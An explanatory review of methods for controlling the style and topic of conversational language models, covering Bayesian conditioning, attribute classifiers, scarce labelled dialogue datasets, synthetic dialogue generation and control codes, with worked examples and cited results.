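# Controlling the style and topic of conversational language models: control codes, reinforcement learning, steering, and the shortage of labelled dialogue

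## How a dialogue model writes a reply, and what it means to control one

A dialogue model is a neural network that takes the conversation so far and produces the next turn. Controlling its style or topic means making that turn polite, for example, or about sport, while still answering what the other person wrote. This is part of controllable text generation, a branch of natural language processing. Most methods start from text that someone has labelled with the wanted property. Conversations labelled this way are rare, so much of the research is about how to do without them.

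Madotto's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Taming the Beast*, describes older dialogue systems as chains of separate modules. One module, the dialogue manager, usually followed hand-written rules that fixed both the content and the style of a response, so a developer who wanted a different tone edited the rules or the templates. A single network trained on transcripts has no such part to edit, because grammar, facts and style are all stored in the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the early work on style concerns chit-chat systems, which are built to keep a conversation going, rather than task-oriented systems, which are built to complete a task, such as booking a restaurant, in as few turns as possible.

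### One token at a time

The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Call the dialogue history x and the reply y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. The model reads x and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first. The program picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then computes fresh probabilities for the second token, and so on until it produces a special token that marks the end. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

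p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The chain rule gives the probability of a reply as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the text before it. A reply whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore has a probability of 0.18. Training raises the probability of replies that people wrote, and it needs no labels because the next comment in a thread serves as the answer.

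*DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) applied this recipe by further training GPT-2, OpenAI's general language model, on 147 million Reddit exchanges from 2005 to 2017. The models came in three sizes, from 117 million to 762 million weights. Crowdworkers compared single replies from the middle-sized model with human ones. They judged the model's reply more relevant 45% of the time and the human's 47%. They judged the model's reply more human-like 45% of the time and the human's 50%. Human replies on Reddit are often erratic or rely on in-jokes, which probably made the model look better by comparison. The test also covered only single replies, which are much easier to get right than a whole conversation.

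BlenderBot, from Facebook, used ten times as many examples. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, pretrained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, with up to 9.4 billion weights. In a comparison with Meena, Google's chatbot of the time, people preferred the 2.7-billion-weight version with pretraining alone by only 53% to 47%, a gap that chance could explain. The team then fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on four sets of conversations in which crowdworkers had shown personality, knowledge and empathy, and the preference rose to 75% to 25%. Those four sets hold about 460,000 turns, far less than the Reddit data. So a small amount of data can change a model's manner a good deal, provided that somebody has collected the right data.

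Neither model had a consistent style. Most remarks allow many good replies, and a model trained on millions of speakers spreads its probability over all of them. Always choosing the most probable reply tends to produce a bland one. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) reports that an earlier network trained on film subtitles ranked "I don't know" first when asked its name or its age. Sampling at random produces livelier replies, but the style may change from one turn to the next. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) compares the result to a chameleon.

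*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a further stage in training today's chat assistants. After pretraining, developers use curated conversations, human feedback and in some cases a written specification to train the model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant. They also train it to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a style, whereas DialoGPT and BlenderBot were not trained to follow such requests.

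### Style, topic and the blurred line between them

An attribute is a property that someone wants in a reply. It can be a style, which is how the reply says things (polite, negative, inquisitive), or a topic, which is what the reply is about (sport, business). This follows the usual distinction between what a text conveys and how it conveys it, which Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021) draw in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*. In practice, researchers often treat whatever their data labels mark as style, according to *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of systems that rewrite text in a new style.

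*Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with both kinds of attribute. Two people are talking about trying bull riding, and one suggests the following week. Without control, DialoGPT produces a vague agreement. Steered towards questions, it produces questions about what bull riding is like and whether the other person does it regularly. Steered towards sport, it produces a suggestion of Wednesday evening and an offer to bring a friend who rides bulls. The business reply mentions the end of a shift in the Middle East, which relates to work but has little to do with the conversation.

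The style "Knowledgeable", one of 217 that Smith and colleagues tried, is harder to separate from content, because a speaker can hardly sound knowledgeable without asserting something. When someone mentioned enjoying a meal with Bach playing, their model's knowledgeable reply was that Bach was a great composer, born in Bavaria. Asking for the style brought in a new claim, and it was false, since Bach was born in Eisenach, in Thuringia. Smith and colleagues also ran a style classifier over several collections of dialogue. In the one whose speakers drew on Wikipedia articles, "Knowledgeable" and "Scholarly" were the most common labels, together covering more than a quarter of the turns. The classifier had presumably learned to spot facts as much as tone.

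Whether a reply has a given attribute can also depend on its context. The same words may be sincere after one remark and sarcastic after another, so Smith and colleagues let their classifier see the previous turn as well as the reply. This raised accuracy over all 217 styles only slightly, from 12.6% to 13.0%.

The overlap between style and content is a serious problem for systems that rewrite existing text. *Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) points out that turning a positive sentence negative changes its meaning, and that putting an expert's sentence into lay terms tends to lose detail. A dialogue model has no original sentence to preserve, so the content of its reply can change along with the style, as long as the reply still fits the dialogue history and contains no false statements.

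### Conditioning on an attribute

The base model, meaning the pretrained dialogue model before anyone adds control, has learned p(y | x), the probability of each reply given the history. Control calls for p(y | x, a), the probability of each reply given the history and the attribute a. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, set out the same gap for text in general, and Bayes' rule bridges it. There are two ways to write the probability that the model produces y and that y has the attribute:

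p(y | x) × p(a | x, y) = p(a | x) × p(y | x, a)

Divide both sides by p(a | x). That term is the same for every reply, so it only rescales the result, and what remains is

p(y | x, a) ∝ p(y | x) × p(a | x, y)

We multiply the base model's probability for each reply by the chance that the reply has the attribute, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For example, someone walks up to a counter and the model has three candidate replies.

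| Candidate reply | Base model's probability | Chance of being polite | Product | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What do you want?" | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.26 |
| "How can I help?" | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.57 |
| "Good morning, how may I help you?" | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.17 |

The products add up to 0.265, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The politest reply is not the most probable, because the base model gave it a low probability to begin with. The curt one still has about a quarter of the probability. If new readers judged replies drawn from the last column, they would call about 52% of them polite, up from 26.5% before. A developer may well want a higher share, and many methods have a setting that gives the attribute extra weight. Squaring the third column, which counts politeness twice, changes the three probabilities to about 0.05, 0.65 and 0.29.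 Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, note that their method allows a similar adjustment, though the result no longer follows Bayes' rule.

The formula matters for the shortage of labelled dialogue because only one of its two factors, p(a | x, y), needs labels. The dialogue model can learn the other, p(y | x), from unlabelled conversation. An attribute classifier, a model that estimates the probability that a text has the attribute, can supply p(a | x, y), and it can be trained on different text from the dialogue model.

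In practice nobody can fill in the table, because DialoGPT's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ different replies of ten tokens. Rejection sampling avoids this by generating a complete reply, keeping it with a probability equal to its chance of having the attribute, and otherwise starting again. In the example this takes just under four attempts on average, but for an attribute found in one reply in a thousand it takes a thousand. Yang and Klein considered the method too inefficient to use.

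A related method that takes less computation is to generate several texts and keep the one that the classifier scores highest. Dathathri and colleagues tried this with GPT-2. The share of texts that people judged to match the target rose from 19.3% to 41.5% for positive or negative sentiment, but only from 11.1% to 15.8% for topics such as space or religion. Selection can help only if one of the candidates fits the target, and GPT-2 often writes something negative unprompted but seldom writes about religion by chance.

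The alternative is to apply the rule at every token. Yang and Klein write it, in the notation used here, as

p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) × p(a | x, y₁, …, yₜ)

Here the last factor is the chance that the finished reply will have the attribute, judged from its opening alone. This is harder to estimate, because a reply that begins with "What" may still turn out polite.

### Where control can act

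A dialogue model can be controlled through its training data and input, through its weights, or through the computation it performs while writing. A survey, *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), divides methods more simply into those applied during training and those applied during use, but some methods involve both. For example, a control code is a tag in the input that names the desired attribute, and it works only because the model was trained on suitable text paired with the same tag. A written instruction to a chat assistant is also part of the input, but it requires no new training for the desired attribute.

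A developer changes the weights by training the model further, either on text that has the attribute or against a reward model, which scores replies as people would. Yang and Klein argue that training on new text has a drawback, because the text differs from the old in many ways besides the attribute and the model picks up those differences too.

Methods that act while the model writes don't change its weights. Some adjust the probabilities of the next token before the program picks one. Others change the hidden activations, which are the numbers each layer of the network computes from the text. Unlike the weights, activations differ with every input. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) includes systems of both kinds. One is PPLM, which uses a classifier to change the activations. Dathathri and colleagues count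 about a thousand weights to train per attribute for a PPLM classifier, compared with 345 million for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 1.6 billion for a model built around control codes.

Wherever control is applied, it moves the model away from what it learned in pretraining, and moving it too far makes the text worse. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over all possible outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, with each outcome weighted by its new probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the example of the counter, conditioning on politeness gives a KL divergence of 0.41 (with natural logarithms), and counting politeness twice gives 1.02.

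### How researchers score the result

Perplexity, the common proxy for fluency, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The scoring model is usually different from the one that wrote the text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. Unusual writing scores badly even when it is good. When Yang and Klein had GPT-2 supply the last lines of Shakespeare's sonnets, its lines had an average perplexity of 44, compared with 334 for Shakespeare's own. Researchers also grade a model by its perplexity on text that people wrote, which can mislead too. The largest BlenderBot had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-weight version, but people who compared the two preferred talking to the smaller one 56% of the time.

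Distinct n-grams measure variety. An n-gram is a run of n words. Li and colleagues count the different single words, or the different pairs, in everything a model has written and divide by the total number of words. A model that only ever answered "I don't know" would score close to zero. The score doesn't measure whether the replies make sense, so words picked at random from a dictionary would score very well.

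Attribute accuracy is the share of replies judged to have the wanted attribute, so it depends heavily on who or what does the judging. If the classifier that steered the model also scores the replies, the result will tend to be too high. It is better to train a separate classifier for scoring, as Madotto and colleagues did, but even its scores can differ widely from human judgments. Dathathri and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model tuned with reinforcement learning to write positive text. A classifier trained on film reviews rated 77.8% of its output positive. Human annotators, who saw each text beside one from PPLM and could answer "neither", rated 13.3% positive. The same model had the highest distinct-word scores in the comparison and a perplexity of 217.

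## Why labelled dialogues are scarce, and what is used in their place

To learn to answer politely, a dialogue model needs training examples that each contain a dialogue history, a reply that fits it and a label for the reply. Polite sentences are easy to find, but a labelled sentence on its own has no dialogue history. In the Stanford Politeness Corpus, for example, human annotators scored the politeness of 5,480 individual requests from Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

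*Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) shows how dialogue quality can fall when a model is made polite without labelled dialogues. Niu and Bansal trained a language model on polite lines from film scripts, without the preceding lines, and averaged its next-word probabilities with those of an ordinary dialogue model. Annotators rated the combination 3.23 for politeness on a five-point scale, against 3.11 for the dialogue model alone, a difference that chance could explain. Ratings for dialogue quality fell from 3.42 to 3.05, because half the weight in each word choice came from a model that did not use the preceding conversation. Niu and Bansal also tried picking each reply from ten stock phrases, such as "no problem" and "thanks for the answer", which raised politeness to 3.66 but lowered quality to 2.99.

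Complete examples are rare partly because people seldom record everyday conversation. *SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) adds that privacy and legal concerns restrict research on existing records, such as text messages. Reddit threads are public and plentiful, but users don't label their comments as polite or cheerful. Purpose-made collections are small. DailyDialog, taken from websites for English learners, has about 13,000 conversations, and PersonaChat, in which paid workers get to know each other, has about 11,000.

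### How far the examples go

Image-Chat (Shuster, Humeau and colleagues, 2018), a set of conversations about photographs, is one of the largest collections with style labels. It has about 401,000 utterances in 215 styles, or roughly 1,850 per style. (Smith and colleagues count 217 styles because two more labels appear on a handful of examples.) Many of the utterances open a conversation and so have no history. The training portion contains 355,862 utterances in 186,782 conversations, so only about 169,000 follow an earlier turn, or fewer than 800 per style.

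Controlling topic as well as style multiplies the number of labelled examples needed. Ten styles and ten topics make a hundred combinations, and 1,850 examples of each combination would require 185,000 labelled replies. Some combinations are also rarer than others in ordinary conversation. Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021), in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, labelled 118,715 sentence templates from task-oriented dialogues. About 5% counted as descriptive, meaning they had more than two adjectives, and 6.6% as negative. If the two attributes were independent, only about 390 templates would have both.

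Without examples that combine attributes, a developer can try to control each attribute separately. Tsai and colleagues trained a model to obey a length label, then used a classifier to favour formal or positive words as it wrote. Used alone, the length label made 96.4% of replies short, and the classifier made 42.5% formal. When they asked for replies that were both short and formal, 55.4% were short and only 2.0% formal. When they asked for long, formal replies, 95.2% were long and 39.1% formal. Formal phrasing usually takes extra words, so the two controls conflict when the reply must be short. Examples that were both short and formal would have shown the model how to combine the two.

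### Paying people to write in a style

To make Image-Chat, Shuster and colleagues showed crowdworkers a photograph and gave each speaker a random style, such as "Peaceful", "Skeptical" or "Miserable". The researchers told the workers, who wrote up to three turns, to be engaging and to treat the style as a trait of the speaker, not of the picture. They monitored the work by hand, banned poor performers and discarded their comments.

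Writing 401,000 utterances would cost about $50,000 before any checking, assuming half a minute per utterance and the $15 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their annotators. The collection still contains doubtful labels. Separate annotators who checked part of it found that 83.1% of utterances clearly fitted the assigned style. Shuster and colleagues did not expect 100%, since a peaceful person need not sound peaceful in every sentence. Some of the other labels are open to argument. In one conversation, a "Miserable" speaker suggests that a wolf is coming to eat them both because the other person talks too much, which a reader could just as well call rude.

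An advantage of assigning styles at random is that style has no systematic link with the subject of the photograph. In found text, style often varies with topic, and encyclopaedic topics, for example, tend to come with a knowledgeable tone. But random assignment also removes the link between a reply's style and the remark before it. People tend to answer bad news with sympathy, whereas an Image-Chat worker may have to answer it frivolously. Smith and colleagues found a weak link of this kind in ordinary dialogue. A classifier that saw only the previous turn guessed the next turn's style label correctly 2.1% of the time, against 0.5% by chance.

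The photographs cause a further problem, because a remark such as "the dog next to the statue seems bored" makes sense only to someone who can see the dog. Smith and colleagues trained a text-only dialogue model on Image-Chat and found that it sometimes referred to a picture that wasn't there, even though its training data also included conversations without images. The styles didn't carry over well to other conversations either. According to a classifier, the model's replies had the requested style 16.7% of the time in Image-Chat conversations and 5.7% of the time in ordinary ones.

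A label can also describe something other than the reply. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 24,850 conversations from 810 crowdworkers. In each conversation, one worker chose an emotion from a list of 32, described an occasion when they had felt it, and then talked about it with a second worker who saw neither the emotion word nor the description. The label therefore records how the first speaker felt. Listeners' most frequent words are much the same across many emotions, with "oh" and "that's" among the top three whether the speaker was angry, disgusted, guilty or ashamed. A model trained on listeners' replies labelled "angry" would learn to comfort angry people. The collection is useful for teaching one style, empathy, in 32 kinds of situation.

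A few workers also wrote a large part of the collection. The median worker took part in 8 conversations and the average in 61, so the collection probably reflects the habits of its most active contributors. Rashkin and colleagues checked random samples of these workers' conversations and limited them to 100 each, but they set the limit only after collecting about 10,000 conversations in total. They also directed workers towards the emotions with the fewest examples, which kept the 32 labels fairly even.

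### Labels from a rule

A program can label existing dialogues if the attribute has a simple definition. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) marked a PersonaChat reply as a question if it contained a question mark. This takes almost no effort, and each labelled reply still comes with the conversation before it. The rule misses "Tell me about your job" and counts a surprised "Really?", but it is right often enough to be useful.

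See and colleagues measured how specific a reply was by the rarity of its words. A word's inverse document frequency is log(R/c), where R is the number of replies in the collection and c is the number that contain the word. A word found in every reply scores zero, and rarer words score higher. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, averaged them over each reply, sorted the replies into ten groups of equal size, and used the group number as the label. This measures only vocabulary, so a reply full of rare words counts as specific even if it makes no sense.

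The same approach failed for repetition. See and colleagues labelled each reply by its overlap with the speaker's earlier turns, so that the model could learn to repeat itself less on request. But speakers in PersonaChat seldom repeat themselves, so the rule found too few repetitive replies for the model to learn what the label meant.

Politeness is harder to define by rule. Niu and Bansal point out that "please" can be more or less polite depending on where it comes in the sentence and what surrounds it. Tsai and colleagues labelled the same templates with rules for some attributes and classifiers for others, then trained a model on each kind of label.

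| Attribute | Source of the labels | Share of training templates | Replies with the attribute after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person pronouns | Rule | 52.9% | 99.9% |
| Seven tokens or fewer | Rule | 31.4% | 96.4% |
| More than two adjectives | Rule | 5.0% | 19.6% |
| Formal | Classifier | 30.6% | 70.0% |
| Positive | Classifier | 39.7% | 17.5% |
| Empathetic | Classifier | 27.7% | 21.5% |
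| Negative | Classifier | 6.6% | 7.5% |

The same rule or classifier that labelled the training text also scored the replies. Scarcity probably explains part of the pattern, since the two rarest attributes gave poor results. But it doesn't explain why "positive", the most common of the four attributes with classifier labels, did worse than "formal". Tsai and colleagues note that formality often shows in particular words, such as "please". The sentiment labels may also have been worse, because that classifier was trained on film reviews, which have little in common with a system's offer to book a table.

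### Labels from a classifier trained on other text

Niu and Bansal needed politeness labels for 245,000 conversations from film scripts. They first trained a classifier on the Wikipedia requests in the Stanford corpus. It correctly labelled 85.0% of other Wikipedia requests but only 70.2% of requests from Stack Exchange, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time. They then trained a version on the whole corpus and used it to label the scripts. Film characters do much more than make requests, so its accuracy on the scripts could well be below 70%.

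Indirect evidence suggests that the classifier was still useful. Niu and Bansal found that its average scores ranked six systems by their replies in nearly the same order as people's average ratings did (a rank correlation of 0.93). But averages hide mistakes about individual replies, and six systems is a small sample. For the main model trained on these labels, Niu and Bansal used the classifier's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, instead of a yes-or-no label. To pick out polite lines for other purposes, they accepted only scores above 0.8, where the classifier was more accurate.

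A model can still learn a style from inaccurate labels. Suppose that half of a set of replies are polite and that a classifier labels 70% of each kind correctly. The replies it marks as polite are then 70% polite, and those it marks as rude are 30% polite. A model that imitates both groups will be noticeably more polite under the first label than under the second. More data makes this difference easier to learn if the errors are random, but doesn't help if they follow a pattern. For example, if the classifier treats every sentence with "please" as polite, a model trained on its labels will use "please" too often.

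Smith and colleagues relied on much weaker labels. They trained their style classifier on the second and third turns of Image-Chat, then used it to label the four sets of conversations used to fine-tune BlenderBot. Its accuracy was 13.0%, about 28 times the rate expected from guessing among 217 styles. This figure understates how much the classifier had learned, because many of the styles are near-synonyms. "Articulate" and "Eloquent" have identical explanatory notes, for example, yet choosing one for the other counts as an error. Some correct labels were also impossible to infer, because the text didn't clearly show the style assigned to the worker.

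The labels also matched what Smith and colleagues knew about the four datasets. In EmpatheticDialogues, the most common label for people describing their experiences was "Emotional", while for their listeners it was "Sympathetic", followed by "Questioning" and "Curious". The classifier had no information about the speakers' roles.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether a label made the reply easier to predict, using BlendedSkillTalk, a set of conversations that mix personality, knowledge and empathy. A model trained with labels on three-quarters of its examples had a perplexity on human-written replies of 10.15 when given no label and 9.44 when given one. A model trained without any labels scored 9.93, so the labels gave a modest improvement that random labels would not have given. However, the classifier had read each reply before labelling it, so the test measures how much information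 a label contains about the reply, not how well anyone could predict the reply in use. A model trained on the labels produced styles that people recognised more often than by chance.

Another approach leaves the dialogues unlabelled and takes the style from separate sentences. In *Stylized Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation via Disentangled Template Rewriting*, Sun, Xu and colleagues wanted replies that drew on a document and were also polite, positive or negative. No dataset combined a dialogue history, a document and a styled reply, so they used ordinary dialogues plus about 27,000 stand-alone sentences for each style. One model writes a plain reply, a second blanks out the quarter of the reply's words most likely to express style, and a third rewrites the reply in the new style.

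Nobody had marked the style words, so to find them Sun and colleagues trained a model on half of the style sentences to fill in missing words, then tried it on the other half. They counted the words that the model restored most accurately as style. In positive reviews, for example, a word like "good" is easier to restore than a word like "pizza". In tests on conversations based on Wikipedia, classifiers gave the negative replies an average style score of 0.78, the positive ones 0.34 and the polite ones 0.29. Each style had its own classifier, so these scores are only roughly comparable, but stand-alone sentences seem to supply some styles much better than others.

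### When the attribute is rare

A classifier's accuracy can be a misleading guide to the quality of its labels. Suppose that 2% of replies in a collection are sarcastic, and that a classifier flags 90% of the sarcastic replies (90% sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90% of the rest (90% specificity). Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 180 of the 200 that are sarcastic and 980 of the 9,800 that are not. Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged replies, or about 16%, are sarcastic.

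In general, if π is the true share of replies with the attribute, the proportion of flagged replies that have it is

(sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The same classifier gives very different results as π changes:

| True share of replies with the attribute | Flagged in 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% |
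| 10% | 1,800 | 900 | 50% |
| 2% | 1,160 | 180 | 16% |

Researchers often test classifiers on balanced sets, as Niu and Bansal did with equal numbers of polite and rude requests, but the collections they want to label are seldom balanced. If a tenth of film lines were polite, and the classifier were right about 70% of the polite lines and 70% of the rest, only about a fifth of the lines it marked as polite would actually be polite. Counting the labels doesn't reveal these errors, and the count itself can be wrong. In the sarcasm example, the classifier would report that 11.6% of replies were sarcastic, nearly six times the true figure.

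Sarcasm is still much more common among the flagged replies than among the rest, of which only 0.2% are sarcastic. A model trained on these labels would learn a difference between the two groups, but if it reproduced the flagged replies faithfully, about five in six of its "sarcastic" replies would not be sarcastic. Raising the threshold for a flag usually increases the share of flags that are correct, but the classifier then misses more sarcastic replies. With 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would flag 198 replies, about half of them correctly.

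A weak classifier may be better used to choose which replies annotators read. To find 180 sarcastic replies, annotators would have to read about 9,000 chosen at random, or 1,160 flagged by the classifier. The examples they keep will lean towards the kinds of sarcasm the classifier already detects, so it helps to add some that it missed.

### Dialogues written by a language model

A language model can start from the label and write a conversation to match. *PLACES* (Chen, Papangelis and colleagues, 2023) did this with ten example conversations that the lead researcher had written in about 45 minutes. Each example had a topic and a line or two of background on the speakers, such as that Alice likes cats and Bob prefers dogs. The team prompted OPT-30B, an openly available language model, with three randomly chosen examples followed by a new topic and background, and the model wrote the new conversation.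 It took further work to supply background for 315 subtopics, from which the team generated 5,592 synthetic dialogues.

Crowdworkers judged 95% of the conversations they checked to be on the requested topic. They rated the conversations 4.82 for naturalness, close to the 4.85 for DailyDialog and the 4.92 for Topical Chat, a collection of conversations about news and facts. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small version of BlenderBot on each of the three sets, using the same number of examples. People who talked to the resulting chatbots found the Topical Chat version more interesting. The other differences between the chatbots were small enough to be due to chance. However, these conversations are labelled by topic, which is easier to request and recognise than style.

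Kim and colleagues built a far larger collection, SODA, which has 1.5 million dialogues. Each dialogue began as an entry in a database of everyday events and people's reactions to them. A program turned the entry, such as someone moving closer to a goal, into a simple sentence and gave the person a name. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2022, then expanded this into a story of two or three sentences, chose a second speaker if necessary and wrote the conversation. The database includes emotional reactions, so 385,000 of the dialogues come with a description of how one speaker feels. As in EmpatheticDialogues, these descriptions cover the speaker's state, not the style of a reply.

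They began with 2.2 million conversations and kept 68.9%. Programs removed those with formatting errors, too few or too many turns, more than two speakers, or a speaker that wasn't human, such as a broomstick. Safety classifiers removed dangerous or toxic material. They used GPT-3.5 itself to check whether each conversation still contained the event it started from. In a sample of 100 that people also checked, 97% of its "yes" answers were correct.

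People who compared 300 synthetic dialogues from SODA with 300 from DailyDialog found the SODA dialogues more natural, more specific and better overall. Each SODA dialogue cost about two cents, so 1.5 million cost roughly $30,000, less than the estimate above for writing Image-Chat by hand.

Synthetic dialogues can be too similar to each other. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a long, deep conversation between two people without giving it a story, the results were less interesting, less specific and less varied in vocabulary than the dialogues in SODA. Much of SODA's variety therefore came from the database. A developer who asks a model for 10,000 cheerful conversations without varying the people and situations will probably get many that are alike. Synthetic dialogues may also take on the generator's manner, which is why Kim and colleagues list their choice of GPT-3.5 as a limitation.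 In a separate comparison, people found ChatGPT's replies more specific but less natural than those of a model trained on SODA. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because ChatGPT was trained to be helpful and informative. A model trained on a chat assistant's dialogues could pick up the same manner.

Dialogue written to fit a label can exaggerate the style. A polite person says many things that are neither polite nor rude, but a model asked for a polite conversation may put a courtesy into every turn. Strict checking can make this worse by keeping only the turns that clearly show the style and discarding the plain ones a real speaker would have included.

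Today's models are much stronger than OPT-30B and GPT-3.5, so fluent text on everyday topics is now easy to generate. At SODA's price, writing 1,850 dialogues for each of the hundred combinations of style and topic would cost about $3,700. Paying someone $15 an hour to check every dialogue, at a minute each, would cost about $46,000. Checking a sample of about a hundred dialogues per combination would cost less, and would give the share with the right style to within about ten percentage points. This is enough to detect a combination that has failed, but it doesn't identify the bad dialogues among those left unchecked.

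People also disagree about style. Niu and Bansal's annotators rated politeness with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Using a language model to check dialogues saves money, but a model that also wrote them may approve its own mistakes. A model that represents sarcasm poorly could write unconvincing sarcasm and then accept it. GPT-3.5 judged its own work well in SODA, but it was checking whether an event had taken place in the text, which is simpler than judging tone.

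Examples of some attributes are still hard to obtain in any quantity. Image-Chat includes styles such as "Hostile", "Cruel" and "Hateful", which a developer might want for a game's villain, but SODA's safety filters would remove many such conversations. Kim and colleagues note that SODA lacks conversations based on science or history, because its source material is about everyday social life. For attributes like these, a developer still needs people to write examples, or at least to find and check them.

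## Control codes: training the model to obey a tag

To teach a model to obey control codes, the developer first labels every reply in the training data. Each label, written c, then goes into the input with the dialogue history, usually as an extra token at the beginning or the end. The model trains on predicting the reply as before, except that it now reads the code as well as the history. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

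loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the reply. In use there is no reply to label yet, so the developer or the user sets c to the attribute they want. Researchers call this conditional training. It teaches the model p(y | x, a) directly, so it needs no classifier while the model writes, and a reply takes hardly any longer to produce than before.

The model learns to use the code only because it helps predict the reply, since the loss contains no term for obeying the code. Suppose half of the people who hear "I got the job" answer "Congratulations!" and the other half answer "So what?" Without a code, the best the model can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms). With a code that always marks the reply correctly as polite or rude, the loss can fall to zero. If the code is right only 70% of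 the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.61, so the code reduces the loss by only about an eighth as much. A code that the model could already infer from the conversation history does not reduce the loss at all.

### Codes that come with the text

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) avoided the work of labelling by using information that already accompanied the text. CTRL is a general language model from Salesforce with 1.63 billion weights. It has no separate dialogue history, so it learns the probability of a text given a code. Its 140 GB of training data included Wikipedia, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news and posts from 45 subreddits (Reddit's themed forums). Each training sequence, 256 or 512 tokens long, began with a code for its source. Many also contained finer codes, such as the star rating of a review or the web address of an article.

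The same opening words led to different texts under different codes. After "My neighbor is", the code "Relationships" produced a complaint about a jerk, and "Legal" produced text about a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool. With no opening words, "Reviews" and a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, while a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. Keskar and colleagues presented samples like these but did not measure how often the codes worked.

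Web addresses gave the widest choice of codes, because users could invent new ones. CTRL was given made-up CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister. It wrote about Bush and Blair when the address was dated September 2007, and about Trump and May when it was dated September 2018. The 2007 article was wrong, since Gordon Brown had replaced Blair that June. The model had learned which names tend to appear near which dates, and a code could trigger those associations whether or not they were true.

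Labels taken from metadata need no extra annotation, but they cover only what the metadata records, mostly a text's source and date, and sometimes its author's rating of something. A developer who wanted politeness could choose a forum where people are usually polite, but the forum's code would also bring in its subjects and layout. When Keskar and colleagues combined a code for a diet forum with an instruction to translate from English to German, the output stayed on weight loss and ran over several connected lines, as the forum's posts did.

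The codes also captured even smaller differences between sources, such as punctuation. Applying Bayes' rule to CTRL gives an estimate of which source a sentence most resembles. For "Global warming is a lie." the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations.

### One code for a whole conversation

See and colleagues used codes to control how often a chatbot asked questions. They pretrained a small network of an older type on 2.5 million exchanges from Twitter, then trained it further on PersonaChat. Their code had eleven values, from 0 to 10, each standing for a share of replies with a question mark. For the value 7, they drew a random set of training replies of which 70% were questions. The value set how often the model should ask, and the dialogue history helped the model learn when a question was suitable. A yes-or-no code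 would have needed another program to decide that at every turn.

The share of replies containing a question rose from 1.4% at the lowest setting to 97.7% at the highest. When See and colleagues also penalised any pair of words the chatbot had already used, to stop it repeating itself, the share at the highest setting fell to 79.7%, because so many questions contain "do you" or "what is". Applying the penalty only when choosing among finished replies raised the share to 99.5%.

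More than a hundred crowdworkers talked to each version of the chatbot and rated it. The most engaging version asked a question in 65.7% of its replies, compared with 50.0% for the version without the code and 28.8% for the people in PersonaChat. The version rated the best listener asked fewer, at 48.9%. Even when the chatbot asked a question in almost every reply, only 11.9% of crowdworkers said it asked too many. But speakers in PersonaChat were told to get to know each other, and people may have less patience with constant questions in other conversations.

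Labels produced by searching for question marks improved the model enough that its most engaging version matched the raw score of a 2018 chatbot competition's winner, which had about twelve times as much training data.

### Codes that the model failed to learn

The method worked less well for other attributes. A code for specificity, with ten levels based on word rarity, changed the replies only slightly. When someone mentioned studying law, a low setting produced "Sounds like you are a great person!" and a high one "That sounds like a rewarding career!" Both replies are sensible, but neither is very specific. A conditionally trained model tends to stay close to the replies in its training data, which keeps it fluent but limits how much a code can change its output.

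The code for repetition lacked examples, but the code for relatedness failed even though every reply could be labelled. See and colleagues wanted to prevent unrelated replies, such as "Do you have any pets?" to someone whose grandfather had just died. They turned each reply and the remark before it into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, measured how similar the lists were and used the result as the code. The model learned only a very weak connection between the code and its replies. Relatedness depends on comparing the reply with the previous remark, whereas a question mark is visible in the reply alone. More labels of the same kind might not have helped, because the model didn't learn what the existing ones meant.

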